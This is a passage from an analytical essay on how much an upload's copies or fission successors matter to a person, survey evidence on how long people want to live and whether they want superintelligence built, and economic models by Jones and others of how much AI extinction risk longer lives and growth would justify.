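Suppose a company can run one simulation of you for four years or two separate simulations for three years each. Every year would be equally good, and you have a full stake in each simulation. Which should you choose?

Two simulations are better on what Gustafsson and Kosonen call the total view, which adds up the well-being of all your successors. One four-year simulation is better on the average view, which treats splitting in two as an even chance of becoming either successor. Gustafsson and Kosonen use the intermediate option in the table to argue against the average view.

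| | First simulation | Second simulation | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long simulation | 4 years | none | 4 | 4 |
| One long and one short | 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two of equal length | 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

Suppose we add a second simulation, which runs for one good year, to the single four-year simulation. This seems at least as good for you, because your relation to the four-year simulation hasn't changed and you now have a second successor with a good life. Suppose we then shorten the first simulation by a year and lengthen the second by two. This seems better, because you lose one good year and gain two. So two three-year simulations are better for you than one four-year simulation.

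*Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* (Gustafsson and Kosonen, 2022) gives a similar argument in which neither successor has to lose anything. Surgeons move the two halves of your brain into different bodies, creating people called Lefty and Righty. If only Lefty survives, and lives for 40 years, that is good for you. It should be at least as good if Righty also lives for 20 years, and better still if Righty lives for 40. So two good successors are better for you than one, which refutes the average view.

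This isn't enough to establish the total view, as Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge, because a second successor could be good for you without being as good as the first. In a comment on Thornley's online summary of his fission paper, one reader suggested counting the best-off successor in full and giving each further successor a smaller weight than the last. If each weight is a quarter of the one before, the single simulation scores 4, the intermediate option 4.25, and the two equal simulations 3.75. You would want the extra one-year simulation but wouldn't shorten the long one to extend it. With these weights, even a billion copies couldn't be worth more than 1⅓ times the best one.

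The drawback is that Righty's life is then worth less to you just because Lefty is doing better. Gustafsson and Kosonen think the value of your relation to Righty should depend only on that relation and the two lives it connects. But they accept that a whole can be worth less than the sum of its parts, so this principle doesn't rule out a limit on the value of having many successors.

### Unwelcome conclusions

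The total view implies that many barely worthwhile lives could be better for you than a few wonderful ones. Ten simulations with a well-being of 100 each add up to 1,000, while 2,000 simulations with a well-being of 1 each add up to 2,000, so you should prefer the larger group. Weak ties also add up, so 101 simulations that each have 1% of a full tie to you would be better for you than one equally happy simulation with a full tie.

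Gustafsson and Kosonen accept these conclusions because a version of the argument through the intermediate option also supports them. A similar problem arises within one life, where enough barely good years could add up to more value than 80 wonderful ones. Gustafsson and Kosonen find this claim less counter-intuitive than the equivalent one about creating different people. Someone who would refuse to exchange a wonderful life for a very long dull one has a reason to reject both claims.

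The average view has stranger results. Suppose you will have one successor with a well-being of 13, and you can add either two successors with a well-being of 1 each or one with a well-being of −1, whose life is worse than nothing. Adding the two good lives lowers the average to 5, while adding the bad one lowers it only to 6, so the average view implies that you should create the successor who suffers. Thornley describes an even worse case, in which Lefty will have a well-being of −100, but you could lower it to −180 and also create Righty at −10. This would raise the average from −100 to −95, even though Lefty would suffer much more and Righty would suffer too.

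The average view also makes backups much less useful. Suppose you die an hour after a scan and someone restores you from it. Counting from the scan, you had two successors, one who lived for an hour and one who might live for centuries. The average view treats this as an even gamble between them, which halves the value of your future, and each later accident halves it again. With an annual death rate of 0.07%, a future with perfect backups would be worth 1,400 + 700 + 350 + … = 2,800 years, even if you never permanently died.

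### How copies multiply the stakes

Uploading is most valuable on the total view, because copies can make more copies. Each copy would have the same self-interested reason to do so as you did. Gustafsson and Kosonen expect the number of copies to grow explosively, which would more than make up for their weakening ties to you.

Suppose you upload today, no copy ever dies, and each copy keeps 99% of its psychology from one year to the next. The value of your future then grows without limit if the number of copies rises by just over 1% a year. At 5% a year, it would take about 340 years for the period after the first century to be worth 10,000 times as much to you as the first century. By then you would have about 14 million copies. If everyone alive today did the same, there would be more than 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) simulations, so the case for the strong form also assumes enough energy and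 computing power to run them.

Copies would have to compete for resources. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that they could avoid some of this conflict by merging as well as splitting. Parfit had imagined beings who divide every spring and merge with one another every autumn, so that nearly everyone would have a stake in everyone else's future. But merging two different minds might be much harder than copying one.

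Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend weighting each view by how likely you think it is to be right. Even a small chance that the total view is right could then dominate the calculation. The weighting requires a way to compare the value of a life on one view with its value on another, and they admit that the total and average views have no common unit.

### Do copies count as existing people?

Carl Shulman has pointed out that a person-affecting view might have to count everyone who splits off from an existing person as an existing person too. If so, the population it protects can grow without limit, and the usual arguments for longtermism apply even if we ignore possible new people. A galaxy full of uploads of today's people would count in much the same way as a galaxy full of new people does for a total utilitarian.

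This depends on how people use the technology. If future societies create most digital minds from scratch, or copy them from people born later, those minds won't count. Anyone who dies before being scanned will leave no successors. The result could also be very unequal. If companies made a trillion copies of one talented engineer and one copy of everyone else, nearly all the people the view protects would be copies of the engineer.

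Shulman's result also depends on what happens to a person who splits. David Lewis thought that if you are going to split in two, two people already share your body, so both successors exist now. On another theory, you survive only if you have exactly one successor, so splitting ends your life and creates two new people. Someone who counts only existing people can then ignore the successors because they don't exist yet.

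But even if you cease to exist in this sense when you split, splitting might not be as bad for you as ordinary death. If Lefty alone would have given you everything that matters in survival, adding Righty doesn't seem to take that away. A person-affecting view could then count Lefty and Righty indirectly, because their lives are good for you. Such a view would give less weight to copies whose ties to you have weakened, whereas a view that counts copies as existing people in their own right would not. Shulman's result disappears completely only if splitting also destroys what matters, or if the person-affecting view doesn't count anything that happens after you cease to exist.

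### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley uses splitting to object to person-affecting views. In one of his cases, shown in the table, Anna can either live an ordinary life with a well-being of 80 or live a short, less happy life before splitting into Lefty and Righty. The numbers for Lefty and Righty cover only their lives after the split.

| | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | none | none |
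| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The unequal split seems better for Anna than staying whole. With Lefty alone she would have 10 + 90 = 100, and adding Righty shouldn't make her worse off. But if Lefty and Righty don't count at all, she should stay whole, because 80 is more than 10. Counting only one of them would be arbitrary, since each can have an equally good half of her brain.

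Perhaps each should count for half. The equal split is then worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, and Anna should still stay whole. But the equal split seems better for her than the unequal one, because Righty gains 50 while Lefty loses only 30. The unequal split was in turn better for her than staying whole. A view that forbids the equal split therefore stops Anna, the only person who already exists, from doing what is best for her. Thornley thinks this goes against the idea behind person-affecting views.

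The remaining option is to count both successors in full. But then the problems of total utilitarianism return. We might have to split everyone alive into vast numbers of people with lives barely worth living, or create a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering.

Thornley also imagines a world in which people split every 70 years, with one successor dying soon afterwards and the other living another 70 years. If 10¹⁷ wonderful lives could follow through such splitting, eight billion people would have to make their own lives barely worth living to raise the odds of that future by about one in 12 million. (Thornley gives an increase ten times as large, but eight billion divided by 10¹⁷ is eight in 100 million.) Total utilitarianism requires much the same sacrifice for the sake of ordinary descendants.

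The reader who suggested shrinking weights replied that these cases are less troubling than the original ones. The reader argued that splitting everyone into barely happy people isn't worse for anyone, because each original person gets an enormous number of successors. On this view, the split is like exchanging a short wonderful life for an extremely long dull one, so the fault lies in how we add up well-being within a life. Thornley answers that each barely happy successor is fully connected to someone who would otherwise have had a wonderful life, which if anything makes the result harder to accept. He also says that the chance of being the one who benefits doesn't make a terrible gamble much more attractive to him.

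The reader's reply is strongest against the case in which everyone splits, since the original people might prefer to split. It is much weaker when the choice is between copying one person and helping another, because the person who goes on suffering gains nothing from somebody else's copies.

Kowalczyk (2020) raises a more general challenge in *Persons, Populations, and Value*. He argues that when people split or live extremely long lives, nearly every theory of personal identity makes identity depend on irrelevant outside facts, and he concludes that it can't matter morally whether a benefit goes to the same person or to someone else. This threatens any view that relies on identity to decide who counts. But Kowalczyk allows that other relations between people at different times could still matter. A person-affecting view could therefore survive his argument if it counted future lives according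 to their ties to people alive today, whether or not those lives belong to the same people.

Thornley's argument supports the person-affecting route to longtermism less than it first seems to. If you count every copy in full, you may reach the same practical conclusions as a total utilitarian, but you also accept the demands that made total utilitarianism unattractive. If that persuades you to give up the person-affecting view, you no longer need uploads to explain why the far future matters. You could instead keep the view and limit how much extra copies can add to the value of someone's future. You would then have to explain why Righty's life matters less when Lefty's goes well, and copying would no longer create astronomical stakes. You could still care a great deal about giving one existing person another thousand years.

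## Surveys and experiments on longer lives and future selves

A life expectancy of 1,400 years is of little use to someone who wants to live only to 85. When pollsters ask people how long they want to live, the answers range from under 80 years to forever and depend heavily on whether people are told to assume good health.

### How long people want to live

For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew Research Center surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone and asked how long they would like to live if they could choose. The median answer was 90 years, about 11 more than American life expectancy at the time, and only 9% chose more than 100. Later in the call, they were asked about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments, about four times the share who had chosen to live past 100, and 56% said they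 wouldn't.

Respondents thought other people would be more eager for the treatments than they were, and 68% expected most people to want them. About half (51%) thought longer lives would be bad for society. Two-thirds expected only the wealthy to get the treatments, and the same share thought scientists would offer them before fully understanding their effects on health. But 54% had never heard of the idea, so many of these were first reactions.

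Pew's question didn't say whether a 120-year-old would be healthy. Anyone who pictured an extra 40 years in a nursing home had good reason to say no. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) tested how much health matters by asking 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. If only their mind or only their body would stay young, 65% chose to live to 85. If both would stay young, 20% chose 85 and 42% chose to live indefinitely.

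That experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the same people answered for each situation and could see that it was testing the importance of health. When Donner and colleagues put a similar question to another 1,500 people, 74% wanted to reach at least 120 with guaranteed health, and 57% did without that guarantee. The difference was 17 percentage points, compared with 45 in the original survey.

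The newest figures come from *My hobby: running deranged surveys*, by the blogger leogao, who paid a polling company to put unusual questions to Americans online. In early 2025, 66% said they would choose to live forever "in perfect health and youth", 14% said they wouldn't and 20% weren't sure. The question let respondents change their minds if they ever got bored, which addresses Bernard Williams's worry about endless boredom. The figures are rough because the samples were only 200 to 500 people and the polling company's terms don't allow leogao to name it.

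| What the question offered | Year published or asked | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Any age you like, if you choose over 100 | 2013 | 9% |
| Treatments that slow ageing, to at least 120 | 2013 | 38% |
| At least 120, with only a young mind or only a young body | 2016 | 35% |
| At least 120, with a young mind and body | 2016 | 80% |
| Living forever in perfect health and youth | 2025 | 66% |

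People told leogao that their main worries were overpopulation and inequality, but a version of the question in which both problems were solved got almost the same result. One reader suggested that people were answering only for themselves, in which case overpopulation would hardly affect their choice. Specifying cryonics as the method made more difference, with only 27% wanting it and 46% against it, even with a guarantee that doctors would revive them within decades to live forever.

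None of these questions specified that friends and family would live as long. Some indirect evidence suggests that company matters. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, who wanted to live to 77 on average, although life expectancy was 81 for men and 87 for women. People who wanted shorter lives tended to be more isolated, ill or worried about money. But lonely people are often ill or poor, so we can't tell from the survey how many would want a longer life if they had company.

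Young people often say they want surprisingly short lives. In *To Live or Die*, 74% of 715 university students in four European countries didn't want to live to 100. In Pew's survey, the median choice was 85 for adults under 30, and younger adults were about three times as likely as those over 65 to choose 78 or less. People may raise their target as they get closer to it, or these generations may differ. If people do raise their target, a 25-year-old's answer of 85 is a poor prediction of what that person will want at 84.

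The questions that include a promise of youth are the most relevant to the 1,400-year figure, because Bostrom assumes treatments that restore youthful health. When asked those questions, most people want far more than an ordinary lifespan. Answers to Pew's question may better predict how people would react to the first real treatments, which would come without that promise.

### The "full cup" view

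Some of the people who would stop at 85 even in perfect health may think that a life of that length is complete. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, which compares a human life to a cup that holds about seventy years. Once it is full, there is little point in pouring in more. On this view, dying at 40 is a great misfortune, but living to 95 isn't much better than living to 75.

The view resembles the idea of "fair innings" in medical ethics, which usually holds that someone who dies young has unfairly missed out on years that other people get. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but on the cup view a life would still be full at about seventy.

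If the full cup view is right, life extension adds very little to what is at stake for existing people. A 30-year-old has about 40 years that count, whether they live to 80 or to 1,400, and an 80-year-old has almost none. Superintelligence might still make life much better, but launching it would risk the young person's 40 years for later years that hardly count.

Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with what now comes with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and dependence on others. He asks us to imagine an old person who is healthy again and whose friends and family can also expect to live very long lives. He sees no reason why that person's years should stop being valuable just because the person was born more than seventy years ago. The survey by Donner and colleagues supports him, because far fewer people chose 85 when both mind and body would stay young.

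*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a small, unpublished survey about the lives people want for others, in which 198 British people chose between possible future populations. 69% preferred 2 million people living 100 years each to 64 million living 75 years each, although the smaller population would have only one twenty-fourth as many years of life in total. The preference for longer lives began to disappear at about 150 years. If people do think a life can be full, this suggests that a full life is about twice as long as the traditional lifespan.

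Bostrom also argues that old people are the best judges of whether life is still worth having in old age. He cites a study by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, which covered 414 patients at four academic medical centres. Interviewers asked them to compare living for a year in their current health with living for a shorter time in excellent health. Only 31% of the patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month in exchange for excellent health. On average, they valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health.

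Preferences varied a great deal, and 6% of the patients would have accepted two weeks or less of excellent health in place of the whole year. The people responsible for making decisions on the patients' behalf tended to overestimate how much time the patients would trade away, one in five of them by at least three months. When interviewed again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to trade even less.

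This is weaker evidence against the full cup view than it looks, because both options the patients compared came after age 80. Suppose each year after 70 counts only a tenth as much as an earlier one. The values of twelve months in poor health and eleven months in good health then shrink by the same factor, so a patient should make the same choice as if those years counted in full. The study helps Bostrom more with its finding that patients who would trade less time were more likely to want resuscitation and other measures to extend their lives, which would be odd if they thought more life was worth little to them.

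The study also left out patients who were too ill or confused to do the interview, and it asked about only one year. Tsevat thought many patients had adapted to their illness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. If so, some refused to trade because they no longer minded their condition very much, not because they thought time was so precious.

### Whether people care less about distant selves

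Even someone who wants a very long life may not care much today about its later centuries. Parfit argued that it can be rational to care less about your future when fewer psychological links connect you to it, and psychologists have tested whether people do.

Bartels and Rips (2010) ran five studies, which Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You* summarises. In the first two, participants rated the psychological connection between two points in their own lives. The weaker the connection, the more they discounted benefits at the later point, whether money or good days at work. In the other three, participants read about characters who went through life-changing events, then decided when good and bad things should happen to those characters. They preferred the good things to come before the change and the bad things after it.

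The preference for early benefits fits Parfit's argument. Preferring to put off burdens is less flattering, because it looks like treating the later self as someone else who can bear them.

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) measured how much continuity people felt with their future selves and also ran experiments that lowered it. With both methods, people who felt less continuity were more willing to take a smaller reward sooner. The experiments are better evidence than ratings alone that the feeling itself affects what people choose, because some other trait might cause both low ratings and impatience.

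Tausen, Csordas and Macrae (2020) note in *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* that studies of future selves have usually taken the "distant future" to mean two to ten years ahead, although a few have looked 40 or 50 years ahead. They asked 500 people online to imagine a Monday at work without having aged physically or mentally. Some pictured themselves at their current age and others at 120, 150, 201 or 501. Each person then rated the experience from 0 (like imagining a different person) to 100 (like imagining themselves).

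People who imagined themselves at their current age gave an average connectedness rating of 82. The averages were 74 at age 120, 72 at 150, 67 at 201 and 70 at 501. People felt less connected to their very old selves, but the 300 years between 201 and 501 made no clear difference.

The ratings don't fit a model in which people's ties to their future selves weaken by a constant 1% a year. On that model, a 36-year-old's tie would be about 19% of full strength to their 201-year-old self and less than 1% to their 501-year-old self. Perhaps people don't think of their future this way, but participants had only 30 seconds to imagine the scene, and many may have pictured their present selves in a later year. Tausen and colleagues also didn't test whether people would make sacrifices for their 501-year-old selves.

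In another study, 38 life-extension supporters from a conference in Berlin felt more connected to their 180-year-old selves than students or online workers did. Thinking about a long life may strengthen this connection, or people who already feel it may be more likely to attend such conferences.

These experiments can't settle how much you should care about your distant future. Bryan and Hershfield (2012) distinguish Parfit's claim about what is rational from the evidence about how people think, and that evidence could just show a common mistake. A 25-year-old who saves nothing for retirement because they feel no connection with their 70-year-old self will still be poor at 70. Bartels and Urminsky changed how connected people felt without changing the lives those people would go on to have, so the feeling isn't a reliable measure of the links Parfit was writing about.

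The results give Parfit some support, because they show that many people's concern for themselves roughly follows the pattern he defended. But someone who thinks only the survival of the same brain matters could accept every result and still say that people discount their future too much.

### Do people want superintelligence built?

Most people who want to live forever in perfect health don't seem to want the technology that Bostrom expects to make it possible. In leogao's polls, 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it a bad one. On AI that improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against.

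Larger polls have also found little enthusiasm for developing advanced AI quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. In it, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. People rated human extinction, loss of human abilities and concentrated power among the strongest reasons against advanced AI, and solving major scientific and social problems among the strongest in favour. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but leogao, who had no such campaign, also found little enthusiasm for speed.

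People can oppose rapid AI development without supporting a permanent ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. When they had to choose between policies, mandatory safety standards were the most popular choice. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation.

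Few polls measure what level of risk people find acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, comes close. It found that 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached the level at which they would push for action. This result doesn't show what that level was, or whether a cure for ageing would raise it.

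### The gap between polls and life-expectancy sums

A simple calculation recommends accepting far more risk than these answers suggest. Bostrom compares never launching superintelligence, which leaves people with 40 years each, with launching it now, which gives them 1,400 years unless it kills everyone. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when:

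(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The calculation assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. If you think the long life would be only *k* times as good as the ordinary one, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 1/*k*, which is 50% when *k* is 2 and about 9% when *k* is 1.1.

People probably do value extra years less than the simple calculation assumes. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even if heads also added an extra year. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. Someone who turned down a 10% risk for this reason would have to think that 1,400 healthy years were only about 11% better than 40 ordinary ones, which is hard to believe of a person who says they want to live forever.

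Many people may doubt that superintelligence would give them those years. In mid-2025, 25% of leogao's respondents thought AI that surpasses humans would ever be possible, and about six months later 35% did. The Future of Life Institute found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, which shows how unsettled opinion is, or how much it depends on the question. Pew's respondents mostly expected life-extending treatments to go to the rich. A poor person who expects to face the full risk of superintelligence without getting the treatments has no reason to accept that risk.

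Bostrom points out that what people say they want can differ from what is best for them personally, because they may care about their grandchildren or future generations, misjudge the risk, or give the answer that sounds respectable. A parent who would take a 20% risk with their own life might refuse it for their child. Whether it would be wrong to impose the risk on people who refuse it is a further moral question.

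Timing also explains part of the gap. The 97% figure comes from a choice between now and never, while many poll respondents want to wait until AI is safe. Waiting is much riskier for some people than for others. In the United States, about 1% of 20-year-olds die within ten years, while about a quarter of 80-year-olds die within five.

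## Economic models of AI growth, death and extinction

A superintelligence that cured ageing would probably also make people much richer, which a comparison of 40 years of life with 1,400 leaves out. Economists have usually started with the money, asking how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024). He found that the answer depends on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already well off, and on whether AI also helps them live longer.

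### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

An extra $10,000 a year could transform the life of someone who lives on $10,000, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing returns to consumption, where consumption means the goods and services people use. A number called γ (gamma) measures how quickly the returns diminish. If γ is 1, doubling your consumption halves how much one more dollar is worth to you. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth.

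To compare wealth with survival, Jones puts a value on a year of life. He values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Spread over 40 years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes annually. He therefore gives a year of life at today's standard of living a value of 6, and being dead a value of 0. The table shows what a year would be worth to someone richer.

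| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so someone who already has a good life would be foolish to risk much of it for more wealth. When γ is 1, each doubling of wealth improves life by the same amount, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any gamble.

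The upper limit on how much wealth can improve a life might rise. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's model in a 2024 online post called *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, relays this objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Inventors keep creating new things to buy, so a person with unlimited money can live better today than they could have a thousand years ago. If AI invents enough new products, extra wealth could do more good than these figures suggest. But some of the most valuable new products would be medicines, whose main benefit is longer life.

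### How much risk is growth worth?

In Jones's first model, a planner chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

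Running the AI for one more year gives people 10% more consumption for the rest of their lives. It also gives them a 1% chance of losing those lives. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, the extra year of AI is worthwhile when:

10% > 1% × *v*

The planner should therefore keep going until *v* reaches 10. The value of *v* starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. To bring *v* to 10, consumption has to reach 55 times its present level if γ is 1, but only has to rise by 57% if γ is 2.

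| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should stop running the AI when *v* reaches 5. Since *v* is already 6, the AI should never run, whatever the value of γ. When γ is 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the total risk worth taking from 33% to zero. Jones says he made up both yearly figures, so his results show how the answer changes with the assumptions but can't be used to decide how much risk to accept.

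The growth rate matters just as much. At a yearly risk of 1%, growth has to exceed 6% for the average American to gain from the gamble. In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks faster growth is quite possible but expects "weak links", tasks AI can't yet do, to delay the largest gains. He adds that weak links could bring the dangers forward, since an AI that was superhuman only at software could already help someone hack a virology lab.

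Poorer people have more to gain from growth. Someone who consumes half the American average and has a γ of 2 values a year of life at only 2.5 times a year's consumption, so they would run even the AI with a 2% yearly risk for about five years, accepting a total risk of about 10%. This assumes that the growth reaches them.

### What changes if people also live longer

Jones's second model has a single choice between using AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the death rate is a constant 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, the death rate either stays the same or falls by half, which doubles life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case. Jones uses 1.01 for γ in the first column because his formula doesn't work at exactly 1.

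| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In 2025 slides summarizing the published version, Jones puts the highest acceptable risk at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and at 25% if AI also halves the death rate.

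With γ at 2 or 3, longer life accounts for nearly all of the risk worth taking. Replacing 10% growth with unlimited wealth adds at most about two percentage points to that risk, while halving the death rate adds about 24. A fourth television is worth little to someone who has three, but another year of life lets them enjoy everything they own for another year. In the model, that year is worth as much as any earlier one at the same standard of living, except for a discount because it comes later.

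Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units", because both change your chance of being alive. Suppose an AI cuts your yearly risk of dying from disease and accidents from 1% to 0.5%, but adds a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction. Your total yearly risk of dying falls from 1% to 0.8%, so you are safer with the AI even if it doesn't raise your income.

Jones's model adds up the years in a life, assuming that extra years keep their value. Someone who thinks later years are worth less, as in one version of Bostrom's 2026 model, would accept less risk.

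### The effect of discounting

When γ is high, wealth hardly matters and the highest acceptable risk levels off near 25%. This figure depends on a discount rate of 1% a year. With a discount rate *r* and a death rate *m*, a life is worth 1/(*r* + *m*) years at full value. Without AI, both rates are 1%, so a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or 67 years. Trading 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile if the risk is below 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

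Jones's planner also counts people born later, and his 1% is the discount rate minus the birth rate. The formula is the same if you leave out births and suppose that living people discount their own futures by 1% a year, so his figures apply equally well on a person-affecting view. The next table uses the formula to show how much the results depend on the discount rate. It leaves out wealth, and its last column uses a death rate of 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

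| Yearly discount | Highest risk if the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | Highest risk if it falls from 1% to 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 93% |
| 1% | 25% | 47% |
| 5% | 8% | 16% |

A discount of 1% a year has much the same effect as psychological ties that weaken by 1% a year. The first row applies to anyone who rejects both weakening ties and pure time preference as reasons to discount.

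A lower discount rate can also change how much risk a planner who cares about future generations would accept. With γ at 2, unlimited wealth and no change in death rates, Jones finds that the lower rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lives at stake count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, since everyone born later lives longer too.

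Much of that 91% comes from population growth. The birth rate in the model never changes, so halving the death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a second example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. There, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results compare using AI now with never having it. A planner who could get the same long lives a few decades later, at a much lower risk, would have a strong reason to wait.

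### Ageing, other growth and the option of waiting

Jones ignores ageing by giving everyone the same death rate at every age. In his model, halving that rate gives people another hundred years of life. A real man's death rate climbs with age, so halving it adds only about eight years. If he had 40 years left, the highest risk worth taking to have 48 instead would be 1 − 40/48, or 17%, even with no discounting, compared with 50% in Jones's model. Curing cancer and heart disease, Jones's examples, would not justify his figures for longer life.

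Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of people, since each person faces the same risk either way. He accepts that many people find extinction worse, and that a planner who agreed with them would be more cautious. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that models of this kind leave out much of what would make life good after AGI arrives if their goal is only consumption, total utility or survival.

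In Jones's first model, consumption grows only while the AI is running. Houlden let it grow by 2% a year at other times and spread the extinction risk over the years of use. With γ at about 1 and Jones's figures of 10% growth and 1% yearly risk, the optimal period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. People have less reason to take the risk if they will get richer without AI, and in another case the planner stopped using it altogether.

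He then let the planner pause to make the AI safer, assuming 30% growth once the AI was running. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3%. When it wasn't worthwhile, it did slightly more harm than good because it delayed growth.

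Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case the best pause was 13 years, long enough to lower the risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025 he reported that an error in this part of the code had sometimes made it miss the best answer, and that a corrected version recommended pauses in some additional cases. His original conclusion that a pause is seldom worthwhile is therefore unreliable.

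In Houlden's model, the downside of waiting is that people get rich later. He holds the population constant, so nobody loses the chance of a much longer life by dying during the pause. An 80-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing would care far more about losing that chance than about getting rich later.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to lower the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

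The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

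Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. In the main case, the best share would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

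Jones then adds a future generation as large as the present population, which triples the value at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Someone who counts only existing people would reach the same figure if a good outcome from AI made their remaining lives three times as valuable. Making those lives 35 times as valuable would raise optimal spending less than proportionally, because spending 29.5% of GDP already removes 87% of the risk that money can remove.

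Longer lives therefore increase both the risk people should accept to get AI and the amount they should pay to make it safer. The prospect of living another thousand years favours accepting a dangerous AI if the only alternative is no AI, but it favours spending heavily on safety first if people are going to build AI anyway.

### Death, extinction and impatience

You have a reason to enjoy things sooner if you might not be alive later. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates two sources of this impatience: the risk that you die while humanity survives, and the risk that everyone dies. It leaves out pure time preference and, like Jones, assumes that death rates don't rise with age.

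A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between these risks. If *m* is the yearly chance of dying alone and *M* the yearly chance of extinction, a benefit next year is worth (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) times as much as the same benefit now. For someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, which leaves no descendants. If the population stays constant, a benefit next year is then worth 1 − *M* times as much, and *m* drops out. Growiec and Prettner also consider evolution's "point of view", in which a child counts for about half because it carries half of a parent's genes. The risk of individual death then lowers the value of future benefits, but less than it does for a selfish person.

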